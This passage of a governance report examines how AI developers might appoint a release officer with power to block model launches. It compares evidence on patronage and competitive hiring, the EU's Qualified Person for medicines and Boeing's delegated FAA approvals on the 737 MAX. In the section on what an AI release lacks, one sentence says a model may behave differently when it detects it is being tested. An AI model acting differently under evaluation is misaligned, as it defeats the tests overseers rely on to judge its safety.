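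The framework also did not define how the company decided whether to deploy a model. It allowed that a model's expected benefits might outweigh a risk found in testing. This is reasonable, since almost any useful model carries some risk, but someone has to weigh the two. A risk owner who thought the risk outweighed the benefits had no stated power to stop the release.

For a time, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba led both research and safety. *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he announced in February 2026 that he was leaving. Another co-founder and at least six researchers had left within a few weeks. An executive with Ba's two jobs could not have been the monitoring executive on the EU's safe route. His departure also illustrates a practical risk of combining the jobs, since a company can lose its heads of research and safety on the same day.

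GPAI Safeguards reports that xAI, unlike Meta, signed the safety chapter of the Code. xAI has therefore committed to allocating all four responsibilities. Its new rules, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June, about a month before the Commission could begin enforcement. xAI does not seem to have announced who now has the final say on a release, or how it chose that person.

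### Ethics boards and internal audit

Two proposals written for AI developers would add people who don't depend on the managers they judge. One of them, *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), is for companies that want such a board to reduce risk. They have to decide on the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership and resources, and whether its decisions bind the company. The paper presents options for each choice and discusses their consequences.

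Choices about a board's powers, its members and their removal depend on one another. A board with binding powers needs members who understand the models, because wrongly blocking or wrongly approving a release could do harm. A board that only advises can have a wider range of members, but the company can ignore it. If the company can also replace members at will, even binding powers may have little effect.

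In 2019, Google dissolved an AI ethics council nine days after announcing it, after a dispute over its members. The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced on 26 March, had eight outside members. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew.

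Google had picked the members at its own discretion. Stated criteria might have helped, because the company would have had to explain in advance whether it wanted a range of political views and what, if anything, would rule a candidate out. But the two sides disagreed about those questions, so a competition might only have started the same argument earlier, though at least before eight people had put their names to the project. For a post with a veto over releases, the episode favors criteria about technical knowledge and independence, on which a company's staff are more likely to agree.

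The other proposal is less open to this sort of dispute. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that developers should have internal auditors, as is already common in large companies. Internal auditors are employees, but they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They would examine whether the company's risk management worked, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and serve as a contact for whistleblowers, but they would not approve releases. The EU's assurance role is much the same.

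At OpenAI, for example, an internal auditor could find out and tell the board how often leadership had rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. An auditor could also check whether an officer had the test results she needed before she signed.

Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on how well the auditors spot bad practice. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards partly address capture by requiring the board to approve the appointment and removal of the chief auditor, so a chief executive cannot quietly replace one who causes trouble. A developer could apply the same rule in its framework to the officer who approves releases, and SB 53 would then require the company to follow the rule for as long as it stayed in the framework.

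## What studies show about competitive and discretionary appointment

Economists have studied competitive and discretionary appointment mostly in governments, whose records cover thousands of officials over decades. Most of their evidence favours competition, although a study of the British navy found that well-connected officers fought better than others. This research measures outcomes that employers want, such as tax revenue, captured ships or surviving patients. The findings apply only partly to someone with a safety veto, who sometimes has to deny her employer what it wants.

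### Colonial governors and party supporters

Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, followed 456 governors of 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, could appoint governors as he pleased. A reform then put the choice under an independent board. Xu counted a governor as connected if he and the minister shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had both gone to Eton or to Oxford or Cambridge. Ministers changed about every three years and governors served for six, so Xu could compare the same governor in the same colony under connected and unconnected ministers.

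Under patronage, governors earned about 10% more when they were connected, because they got better-paid colonies. They also raised 4% less revenue a year than they did in the same post without a connection, partly because they granted more exemptions from trade taxes. Both gaps disappeared after the reform.

The same governor did worse while a friend was in office, so some of the damage came from how he behaved once he had the job. A governor whose patron would look after his career had less need to impress anyone. A safety officer whose old friend runs the company might likewise read the test results less carefully. But officials in London wanted revenue, whereas a chief executive may not want a safety officer to refuse a release, and a friend may find it easier to refuse him. Xu's measures are also rough. Two men could count as sharing ancestors even if they were 16 steps apart on a family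 tree, and revenue is a poor measure of how well a governor served the people he ruled.

In Brazil about 70% of public jobs go to people who pass an examination, but mayors can fill many of the others at their discretion. Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020), in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, tracked about two million local candidates and campaign donors from 1997 to 2014. They compared the winner's and loser's supporters in mayoral elections decided by less than five percentage points. Luck decides many such races, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Backing the winner raised a supporter's chance of having a public job from 22.5% to 33%, and most of the increase came from jobs that require no examination.

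The least qualified supporters gained the most from a mayor's victory. For jobs that need a university degree, it raised the chances of being hired by 6.9 percentage points for supporters without a degree and by 5.4 points for supporters with one. Qualified people were still much more likely to get these jobs, so mayors did consider competence, but they gave it less weight when the applicant was a supporter. When a party later lost power, its supporters soon lost their jobs, which suggests that mayors hadn't hired them for talents others had missed.

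Colonnelli and colleagues could not establish whether public services suffered as a result. They also cite another Brazilian study, of ordinary party members, that found no significant fall in quality. A chief executive has more reason than a mayor to hire well, because bad staff cost the company money. That reason is weaker when choosing someone to hold a safety veto, because much of the harm from a bad approval would fall on people outside the company.

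### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined whether managers know things about candidates that no test can pick up, as a leader might claim. It studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and hiring managers were free to ignore the rating. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because they paid for several weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

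Among 445 managers, new workers stayed 6 to 7% less time when a manager's rate of overruling the test was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a typical manager and one in the top sixth). At the firms that measured output, these workers were not noticeably more productive. This is evidence against the idea that managers overruled the test because they knew better, since the ones who did it most should then have found the best workers.

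Hoffman and colleagues also found cases where a manager hired a red applicant first and a green one from the same pool in a later month. The green hires stayed about 14% longer. This makes it harder to argue that the managers who overruled the test had weak green applicants to choose from.

The firms did not record job offers, so some apparent overruling may be green applicants turning them down. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private knowledge may be worth more in skilled and complex jobs, and a release officer's job is certainly one of these. There is also no equivalent test for release officers. The company that designed the test in the study matched applicants' answers to the later performance of people in the same job, but no AI developer seems to have had more than a handful of people in a post with a safety veto.

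### Admirals who promoted their relatives

In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu (2019) reached a much more favorable conclusion about discretion. They collected the records of 5,848 British naval officers and 3,904 ships from 1690 to 1849. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, had wide discretion over promotion to post-captain, the rank that led to command of larger warships. Voth and Xu counted an officer as connected if he was related to either of the two most senior men in the navy.

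Before promotion, connected and unconnected officers had similar records. Afterwards, the connected ones had about 0.13 more captures, sinkings and other actions a year, a large gap given that the average was 0.18. The gap persisted when Voth and Xu allowed for the ship and its crew, which suggests that better ships from their relatives don't fully explain it. In 172 duels between single ships, mostly chance meetings at sea, British captains won two thirds, and connected captains were 23 percentage points more likely to win than unconnected ones.

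The difference came mainly from inconclusive duels. Nearly a quarter of the unconnected captains' duels ended without a winner, compared with almost none of the connected captains'. Voth and Xu suggest that admirals could recognise tenacity, risk-taking and stubbornness in their own relatives. Tenacity and stubbornness, at least, would also help a release officer.

However, the navy required officers to serve for six years and pass an examination before becoming lieutenants, so the admirals chose among people who had already shown they could sail a ship. When admirals favoured relatives regardless of merit, the connected officers they promoted performed worse. Promotions followed merit more closely in wartime, when a bad captain could soon lose a ship. A chief executive who picks his own safety officer is closer to an admiral in peacetime, because he may never find out that he chose badly.

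Private knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Voth and Xu later found in *Legacy on Deck* that naval officers' sons captured a third more enemy ships than other officers, even when their patron had died. Families may have passed on skill as well as influence. If so, the admirals' relatives may have done well partly because they grew up among sailors, and a fair competition might have picked many of them too.

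### What examinations changed

British India also provided a nearly direct comparison between patronage and examinations. The East India Company's directors used to nominate its civil servants. About 23% of nominees were a director's relatives, another 55% came from the directors' wider circles, and some nominations sold for as much as £3,500. From 1857, recruits could enter only by competitive examination. Robertson (2026), in *Civil Service Exams and Bureaucrat Performance*, compared the two kinds of recruit as heads of Indian districts between 1846 and 1885.

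Officers chosen by examination were about 18 percentage points more likely than patronage appointees to earn a good mention in annual evaluations, a relative improvement of at least 70%. They did not collect more land tax. Famines may have been up to a third rarer in their districts, though this result depends on which famine records one uses. Nearly all the improvement came from the officers with the highest exam marks. Those with the lowest marks were no better than the patronage appointees, so a developer gains little from a competition that attracts only mediocre candidates.

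The examination also seems to have kept out good people. The few Indians who passed did far better than their British colleagues in later tests on law, history and languages, which suggests that Indians had to be much more capable to get in. An AI developer could make a milder version of this mistake by asking for experience at a leading AI laboratory, when some of the best candidates may be auditors or security engineers who have never worked at one.

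Results in the United States were more disappointing. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced exams for some employees in the largest customs districts, when customs brought in more than half of federal revenue, according to the Cato Institute. In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, Moreira and Pérez (2024) used personnel and financial records to show that, after the reform, employees in posts that required exams had better professional backgrounds and left less often, but the districts did not collect revenue significantly more cheaply.

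Moreira and Pérez blame this partly on gaps in the reform. Districts had a reason to hire more people into posts exempt from the examination, and the government kept choosing the top managers as before, although those managers seem to have mattered for results. OpenAI left a similar gap when it advertised for a Head of Preparedness but not for the chair of its Safety Advisory Group.

Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, found that deaths in Chile's public hospitals fell by 8% after the government introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for their chief executives. A change in the mix of patients did not explain the fall. Their data covered more than 180 hospitals, according to Columbia Business School. Executives who had studied management replaced doctors who hadn't, and the gains came from the hospitals that recruited better people. The higher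 pay may have attracted some of them, so the gains can't be attributed to competitive recruitment alone.

Local politicians in Chile largely chose school principals at their own discretion until a 2011 reform required an open process that ended in a shortlist, according to Public Policy Institute's *Competition and Transparency in Public Sector Recruitment* (2025). In *Managers' Productivity and Recruitment in the Public Sector*, Munoz and Prem (2024) estimated how much each principal added to pupils' achievement and found that public schools appointed more effective principals after the reform. Because a shortlist leaves some discretion over the final choice, this is decent evidence for letting a leader choose from a list that other people have drawn up. But pupils' yearly exams provide a way to measure a principal's effectiveness, and no comparable measure exists for a release officer.

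### What a competition can measure

How well a competition selects people depends on its methods of judging candidates. Psychologists rate each method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, on a scale from zero (no predictive value) to one (perfect prediction). Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-estimated these figures from decades of earlier research in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and found most of them considerably lower than psychologists had believed.

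The dispute is about how much to adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance. Employers can observe only the performance of people they hired, who tend to have similar, high scores. This makes the scores look less useful than they would be across all applicants, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often adjusted too much, especially in studies that tested existing employees instead of applicants. They estimated the correlation for cognitive tests at 0.31, down from the earlier estimate of 0.51.

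| Method | Validity | Chance that the higher scorer of two candidates performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and marking scheme for everyone) | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample (a piece of the real job) | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the validities, assuming that scores and performance both have the usual bell-shaped distribution. Choosing by coin toss would give 50%, so a validity of about 0.4 is useful but modest. At that validity, scores account for about 16% of the variation in performance. If five people apply and the top scorer gets the job, she still has roughly a 30% chance of performing below the average of the field. A company can do better by combining several methods, provided they don't all measure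 the same thing.

Some specialists think the new estimates are too low. They object that Sackett and colleagues left out the correction in too many cases and did not account for job complexity, although cognitive tests may predict performance better in complex jobs. But even at the old figure of 0.51, the higher scorer would be the better performer only 67% of the time.

A more serious weakness of these figures for a safety veto is that most of the underlying studies measure performance by a supervisor's rating, and a release officer's supervisor may be the person whose launch she has just blocked. Integrity tests mostly cover honesty, reliability and attitudes to rules. Someone could score very well on all of these and still give way to a chief executive she likes and respects. The validity of 0.31 is therefore weak evidence of whether she would refuse him.

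### A small field with many ties

An employer can normally check its hiring methods against results, but this is hard for release officers if serious flaws are rare. Suppose an officer reviews ten models a year, and one in fifty has a flaw bad enough to justify stopping it. She would see such a flaw about once every five years, and none of OpenAI's three heads of Preparedness seems to have stayed in the role for even one year. Over a year, almost any officer would have a good record, including one who approved everything.

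The number of candidates also matters. In another invented example, a chief executive knows two colleagues so well that his judgement of them has a validity of 0.6, far higher than any method in the table. If he picks the one he rates higher, he can expect someone about 0.34 standard deviations better than the average candidate. A competition with a validity of 0.4 gives 0.47 if five people apply and 0.62 if ten do, assuming the applicants are as good on average as his two colleagues. With only two applicants it gives 0.23, so the chief executive's own choice is better.

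The benefit of competition depends heavily on finding more candidates, so a developer that expects only two serious ones may not gain much from it. The example also assumes that the chief executive wants the best officer rather than the most agreeable one.

Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, and some still own shares in one. Shares in a competitor can also bias an officer, by giving her a reason to block a release. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave hardly anyone who can interpret the test results. It seems more sensible to ask candidates to declare their ties before the competition begins, require the winner to sell her shares, and keep people with a stake in the launch off the selection panel. Bias from friendships is harder to remove.

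### A possible selection exercise

Since serious flaws are rare, a developer could present candidates with one. It could take the file from an old release, remove the names and anything secret, and give each candidate a day to review it. The file would open with a three-page summary that recommends approval, followed by the test results, a description of the safeguards and a long appendix of raw records.

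The flaw is in the appendix, where the dates show that staff ran the biological weapons tests before the last round of training. The results therefore describe an earlier version of the model, which the summary doesn't mention. The file also contains a decoy, an alarming conversation with the model that, according to a footnote, came from a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off.

Each candidate also gets a second file that contains a decoy but no serious flaw. Without this file, candidates could do well by refusing everything, even though a release officer who refuses everything is also useless.

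The exercise could then go as follows:

1. The candidate may question an engineer, who answers truthfully but volunteers nothing.
2. She writes down a provisional decision on each file, her estimate of the probability of serious harm, and what evidence would change her mind.
3. Someone playing the chief executive telephones about the flawed file. A competitor will launch on Thursday, he says, everyone else has signed, and she is the only person in the way. He offers no new evidence.
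4. An hour later the engineer sends fresh results from the final version of the model. They settle most of the doubts but leave out the most dangerous test.
5. She makes her final decisions and explains any changes.

A good candidate would spot the dates, hold firm on the telephone, and then narrow her objection to the missing test once she sees the new results. A candidate who gives way during the call has yielded to pressure, and one who ignores the new results is being stubborn. If the exercise stopped after the call, assessors could mistake that stubbornness for courage. Admiral Rickover's interviews for the American nuclear navy also put candidates under pressure, but in this exercise the assessors know what is in the file and can judge whether the candidate was right to resist.

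Two assessors from outside the research and product teams should mark the written answers separately, with names removed and against a scheme they agreed beforehand. Experienced reviewers should try the exercise before candidates do. If none of them finds the flaw, it is too well hidden for the exercise to distinguish between candidates.

The exercise would show fairly directly whether someone can find a gap in technical evidence, ask useful questions and explain a refusal to people who don't want to hear it. It would also test the high-stakes judgement that OpenAI wanted in its Head of Preparedness.

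Two files are a small sample, though. If a strong candidate judges 80% of files correctly and a weaker one 60%, the strong candidate scores higher on two files only 46% of the time. They tie 39% of the time, and the weaker one scores higher the other 15%. With six files, the strong candidate scores higher 68% of the time, but six days of unpaid work would put off many good people, so the company should pay candidates for their time. Marking the reasoning as well as the decision would also help, because a candidate can reach the right answer by luck.

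The exercise would reveal much less about courage. In the real post, the officer could lose her job for refusing, whereas in the exercise refusing helps her get one. Candidates will guess that the phone call is a test of nerve. One day also can't show how she will behave after three years of working with the people whose releases she judges. The governors in Xu's study did better or worse depending on who was minister, which no examination at the start of their careers could have predicted.

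Candidates in such a small field will talk to one another, so the flaw has to change each time. Internal candidates may remember the release, and a competitor's employee may still learn something useful from a redacted file.

Past conduct is probably a better guide to courage. The panel could ask each candidate about a time when she opposed someone who could have damaged her career, then speak to the people on both sides of the dispute. Some good candidates will never have faced such a choice, and confidentiality agreements may prevent others from describing theirs. If the chief executive has seen a candidate take such a risk, he could describe it in writing, and the panel could check his account with other people who were there.

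## The Qualified Person who releases medicines in the European Union

No company may sell a batch of medicine in the European Union until a Qualified Person (QP) has certified it. The manufacturer chooses and pays the QP, a named individual, but must pick someone with the education and experience the law requires. None of the AI laws described above sets such requirements for a developer's release officer.

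*Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets out the main rules for the Qualified Person (QP), and the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives guidance on applying them. A regulator, rather than the QP, decides whether a medicine is safe and effective in general. It does so before the first sale, when it grants a marketing authorisation that fixes how the company must make the medicine and which tests it must pass. The QP has to establish that each batch meets those requirements. The QP does this as the company's own officer, unlike the Boeing employees who approved aircraft designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

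### One batch, from the factory to the register

Suppose a factory in Ireland presses a batch of blood pressure tablets and a factory in Germany packs them. Each factory must have at least one QP. The Irish QP signs a statement that her site followed the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice and its written agreement with the German site. The German QP certifies the finished batch. The two may share responsibility if a formal document sets out each person's duties, but the German QP must still take account of any fault at either site that could affect compliance.

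She must personally make sure of three things: that the factory's licence allows the certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that the certification goes into a register. Annex 16 lists 21 further points. She is responsible for all of them, but trained staff or outside firms may do the work. Among other things, they check whether:

- the company has documented the whole supply chain
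- auditors have inspected the factories and the maker of the active substance
- the finished tablets pass the tests in the marketing authorisation
- staff have investigated any odd results thoroughly enough to support a certificate
- a current complaint or recall casts doubt on the batch

The Commission accepts that a QP has to rely on the company's quality system, because nobody could check all of this alone. But it expects her to have continuing assurance that her reliance on it is justified.

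The Qualified Person has limited room for judgement. Suppose a drying oven in Ireland ran a few degrees too hot for 20 minutes. If the tablets fail a registered specification, she cannot certify the batch. If they meet every specification, she may certify it, provided that staff have investigated the fault, corrected its cause and concluded that its effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

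If the Qualified Person is satisfied, she signs and dates a certificate and records it in the register, which inspectors can consult for at least five years. If she refuses, the batch stays in quarantine, behind physical barriers or computer controls that keep it out of saleable stock.

The directive gives the chief executive no power to overrule the QP. It doesn't expressly forbid a manufacturer with several QPs from asking another one to look at the batch. The second QP would have to certify the batch in her own name, which is some deterrent. However, the register records certificates, so the first QP's refusal might not appear in it. An AI developer that copied the scheme would do well to record refusals too.

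### The legal qualifications, and what the new law changes

A manufacturer must have a QP at its disposal to get a licence, and the national authority may ask for more information about the QP before granting it. According to *How to become a QP in Europe*, the authority also registers each QP, and its requirements may differ from those of other member states.

The EU has just revised the law. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, adopted the new rules on 28 September 2026 (Mondaq, *A New Era For EU Pharma*), and Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November (European Parliament, *EU:n lääkealaa koskevat uudet säännöt*, 2026). Many of the provisions apply only after a transition period of 24 months from official publication (Sidley, *EU Pharma Package*, 2026), so the 2001 rules will probably govern QPs until about the end of 2028. The right-hand column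 below follows the Council's compromise text (2026).

| | 2001 directive | Revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Normally four years, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology | Apparently adds biomedical engineering, biotechnology and chemical engineering |
| Subjects | Twelve, including analytical chemistry, microbiology, pharmacology and toxicology | Apparently eleven, without pharmacognosy (the study of medicines from plants and animals) |
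| Practical experience | Two years of analysing and testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer, or less after a longer degree | Two years full-time, or the part-time equivalent, covering manufacture, supply chains and regulation as well as testing |
| Residence | No requirement | Must live and work in the EU |
| Suspension | Member states may suspend a QP when proceedings against her begin | The same, and the suspension applies to all the manufacturing licences concerned |

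The revision also makes the manufacturer and the QP responsible for ensuring that her experience suits the products she certifies. This fills a gap, because two years of testing tablets may not prepare a QP well to certify a gene therapy. Annex 16 already requires detailed knowledge of the steps for which a QP takes responsibility, and she should be able to prove that she has kept up her training. But *QP Education and Qualification* points out that EU law does not require a special course for QPs.

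National authorities have interpreted the experience requirement differently. *Authority uses Margin of Interpretation regarding Qualification as QP* contrasts Denmark, which accepts experience in production or quality assurance, with Germany, which requires two years of analytical work. The new wording seems closer to the Danish approach. But *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* concludes that the new conditions "do not bring a real relief", perhaps because the long degree requirement remains.

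### How far the law limits the employer

The law sets minimum qualifications, and the manufacturer can appoint anyone who meets them. It doesn't have to advertise the post, compare candidates or explain its choice. The British navy had a similar practice of letting admirals promote their relatives only after they had served at sea and passed an examination. Such requirements keep out incompetent favourites but not competent ones who give way easily, and they may exclude an excellent candidate who has the wrong degree.

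The directive requires surprisingly little independence. A licence holder with the right qualifications may act as his own QP, so the owner of a small company can certify the medicines he sells. No rule requires a QP to report to the board or stay out of production, and QPs lack the special protection from dismissal that EU law gives data protection officers.

The QP does have some practical leverage. The manufacturer must have a QP available "permanently and continuously", and must tell the authority immediately if it replaces one unexpectedly. A company that dismissed its only QP for refusing a batch could not sell anything until it found another, and would attract the regulator's attention while it looked. OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have had no Head of Preparedness for about ten months in 2025 and early 2026, and nothing obliged it to stop releasing models. The directive also requires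 the manufacturer to give the QP the facilities she needs. Under the revision, a company that makes medicines at several satellite sites must match the QP's resources to the number of sites and the work they do. A similar rule for AI could tie a release officer's staff to the number of models she reviews.

The Qualified Person answers personally for her certificates, although the company that holds the marketing authorisation is ultimately responsible for the medicine. Under the directive, member states enforce her duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. A state may suspend her as soon as proceedings against her begin. National law determines whether she can also be fined or prosecuted.

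The manufacturer needs only "the services of" a QP, so it can use a contractor. The formula from the first section, p > qD/R, gives a rough idea of how this changes her incentives. Suppose an employed QP has a 30% chance of losing her job if she refuses a batch, and would certainly lose it through suspension if she certified one that then did harm. The two losses are equal, so on self-interest alone she refuses only when she thinks harm is more than 30% likely. A contractor with five equal clients and the same 30% chance of losing a client she refuses puts only a fifth of her income at risk, but would lose all of it in a suspension covering all five licences, so her threshold is 6%. A client can drop a contractor more easily than it can dismiss an employee, but even if the chance were 90%, her threshold would be only 18%.

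These figures are invented, and they leave out the chance that nobody traces the harm to the batch. A contractor who depends on one large client is also in much the same position as an employee. But the example suggests that an outsider with several clients may find it easier to refuse than someone with a single employer. This would be harder to arrange for AI, because developers may not want the same person to see both their secrets and their competitors'.

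It is difficult to tell how often manufacturers put commercial pressure on their QPs, because a certificate signed reluctantly looks like any other. The stakes are usually lower than in AI, though, because a manufacturer normally loses only the refused batch and can go on selling the others, while a developer whose new frontier model is refused can lose a whole launch.

### The American quality unit

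American drug manufacturers must give the power of approval to a department. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019) requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records for errors and approves or rejects products that another company makes under contract. According to FindLaw's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, it approves or rejects any procedure or specification that affects a drug's strength, quality or purity, and the manufacturer must put the unit's duties in writing.

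The rule doesn't require the unit to include a named person with a particular degree. A department has some advantages over an individual. It can keep working when someone is ill, its members can correct one another, and a manager who wants a bad batch approved may have to persuade several people. But it is harder to hold any one member responsible, and the employer has more freedom in choosing the members.

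FDAnews published inspectors' findings about a manufacturer where someone outside the quality unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream, an anaesthetic, after personally approving its manufacturing and quality records. The company's written procedures had left out the unit's authority to approve and reject batches. The findings give no motive, so they aren't evidence of commercial pressure, and they don't establish that the cream was faulty. But they illustrate how a department can lose its veto without anyone overruling it. The same could happen to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or Google's Launch Review forum if staff were unsure which releases those bodies had to approve.

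A missing signature from a named person is probably easier to notice. In the EU, an inspector can look for the QP's name in the register and check whether the batch has a certificate. Regulators outside the EU, including the US Food and Drug Administration, have been invited to copy Annex 16 into their own guides, according to *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* In August 2026, US regulations still gave release authority to a quality control unit (eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*). Proving that either system produces safer medicines would be hard because so many other rules differ too.

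### When the standard itself is wrong

Appointing better QPs would not fix one weakness in the QP system. Some sartans, a common group of blood pressure drugs, turned out to contain nitrosamines, impurities that can cause cancer. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* describes a proposal to tighten the EU's manufacturing rules in response. The proposal attributes the problem to manufacturers knowing too little about their processes and products during development, and to poor manufacturing practice among suppliers of the active substances.

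No batch can go on sale in the EU without a QP's certificate, so QPs presumably certified the contaminated batches sold there. They may have done so without being careless or under pressure. A QP who compares a batch with its specification will miss an impurity that the specification doesn't mention, unless something else in the records makes her suspicious. She might have learned of the suppliers' poor practice from audit reports, but only if the auditors had noticed it. Being braver or having a more secure job would not have helped her find the problem.

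### What an AI release lacks

The QP system works mainly because the marketing authorisation defines a good batch before production begins. It sets the tests and the limits, and the regulator has approved both. A frontier developer sets its own thresholds and has to interpret much less reliable tests, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

How often a QP makes these decisions matters almost as much. If she reviews 500 batches a year and one in fifty has a fault that should stop its release, she gets about ten chances a year to catch one, so her employer and the inspectors can soon learn how well she does this. The release officer imagined in the previous section gets one such chance every five years. A new model is also supposed to differ from the last one, unlike successive batches of a medicine, which are supposed to be identical.

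Approving a new model is therefore more like the regulator's original decision to authorise a medicine than the QP's decision to release a batch. No regulator makes the equivalent decision for AI, so a developer that gave a QP-style officer the whole decision would be asking her to set the standard as well as apply it.

However, such an officer would be well suited to certifying that the model about to be released is the version staff tested, that the promised safeguards are switched on, and that every required test is complete. These are factual questions with written answers, and they come up at every release and every significant update. A QP would look for problems like the out-of-date tests in the selection exercise above. Someone else, with broader judgement, would still decide whether the tested model is safe enough.

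Legal qualifications would be harder to transfer. There is no established degree in judging frontier models, and a fixed list of subjects would soon be out of date. Pharmacognosy has been on the EU's list since at least 2001 and will probably stay there until 2028, which does little harm in a field as old as pharmacy. For AI, a requirement for practical experience, such as two years of testing models for dangerous capabilities, would probably stay current longer than a list of courses, but it would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

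## Boeing employees who approved designs for the US aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets aircraft makers' employees approve much of their company's work on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed its own. They handled most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress tightened the rules in 2020. An AI developer that picks its own release officer is in much the same position as Boeing, which paid these employees and wanted their approval.

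### How the FAA delegates

Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner, it must show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Congress first allowed officials to delegate such findings in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. An employee who makes a finding for the FAA, such as by approving a design or witnessing a test, must follow the agency's policies. While doing this work, she is legally distinct from her employer and must act independently of it.

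Under the older system, the FAA appointed representatives one by one. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants. In 2005 the agency created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company, which sets up a unit of employees to make the findings. The table follows *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

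| | Individual representatives | Members of Boeing's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
| Who paid them | Their employer, or their clients if they were consultants | Boeing |
| Whom they reported to | An FAA contact oversaw their work for the agency | Boeing managers and advisers, who stood between them and the FAA's experts |
| Who could remove them | The FAA could withdraw their authority | The FAA still could, but Boeing ran the unit |

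The FAA wanted to save its experts' time, partly by reducing the questions they got from Boeing's representatives. It intended to delegate approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved in the rest. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to supervise a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people.

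Removal was rare and slow under either system. The FAA took more than three years to drop one representative whose work had worried it since 1997. Even so, the committee quotes a former Boeing engineer who served under both systems and recalled that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought this check had disappeared. In the formula from the first section, the old system gave representatives a higher R, the personal penalty for a bad approval. Boeing could presumably fire its own employees under both systems, so that threat was not new.

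### A question about one sensor

The 737 MAX had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed and gave a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly unless the pilots knew how to stop it. Boeing's version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker used two sensors.

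On 17 December 2015 a Boeing engineer who belonged to the unit emailed colleagues to ask whether a single failed sensor could cause MCAS to act on false readings. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned the software and gave it more control over the aircraft. During a test flight on 13 June 2016, MCAS countered the pilot's attempts to adjust the controls. The same engineer studied the flight data and recommended that Boeing investigate the problem through its formal reporting process.

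Two days after the flight, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. Another engineer thought that a pilot fighting the software might gradually lose the aircraft's balance, but didn't regard this as a safety issue. On 22 June a review meeting concluded that the behaviour seen in the test broke no real requirement and was easy to fix. Other systems would also react to a faulty sensor, and the minutes record "No need to redesign to address this." The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Nobody had told it about the engineer's concerns, and no rule required anyone to do so.

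Boeing told the committee that a group of technical experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and decided, based on their collective expertise, that a crew could manage it with well-understood techniques. The minutes broadly support the claim that the group believed this. But one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Several members of the unit knew about the simulator test and did not tell the FAA, again because no specific rule required them to.

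The engineer who asked about the sensor got wrong answers from his colleagues, though there is no sign that anyone threatened him. He needed a second opinion from someone outside the project, but Boeing's procedures made it harder to get one from the FAA. An international team of regulators later reported that these procedures prevented the "free communication" of concerns to the agency.

The FAA might not have settled the matter correctly either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that senior FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for example over the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

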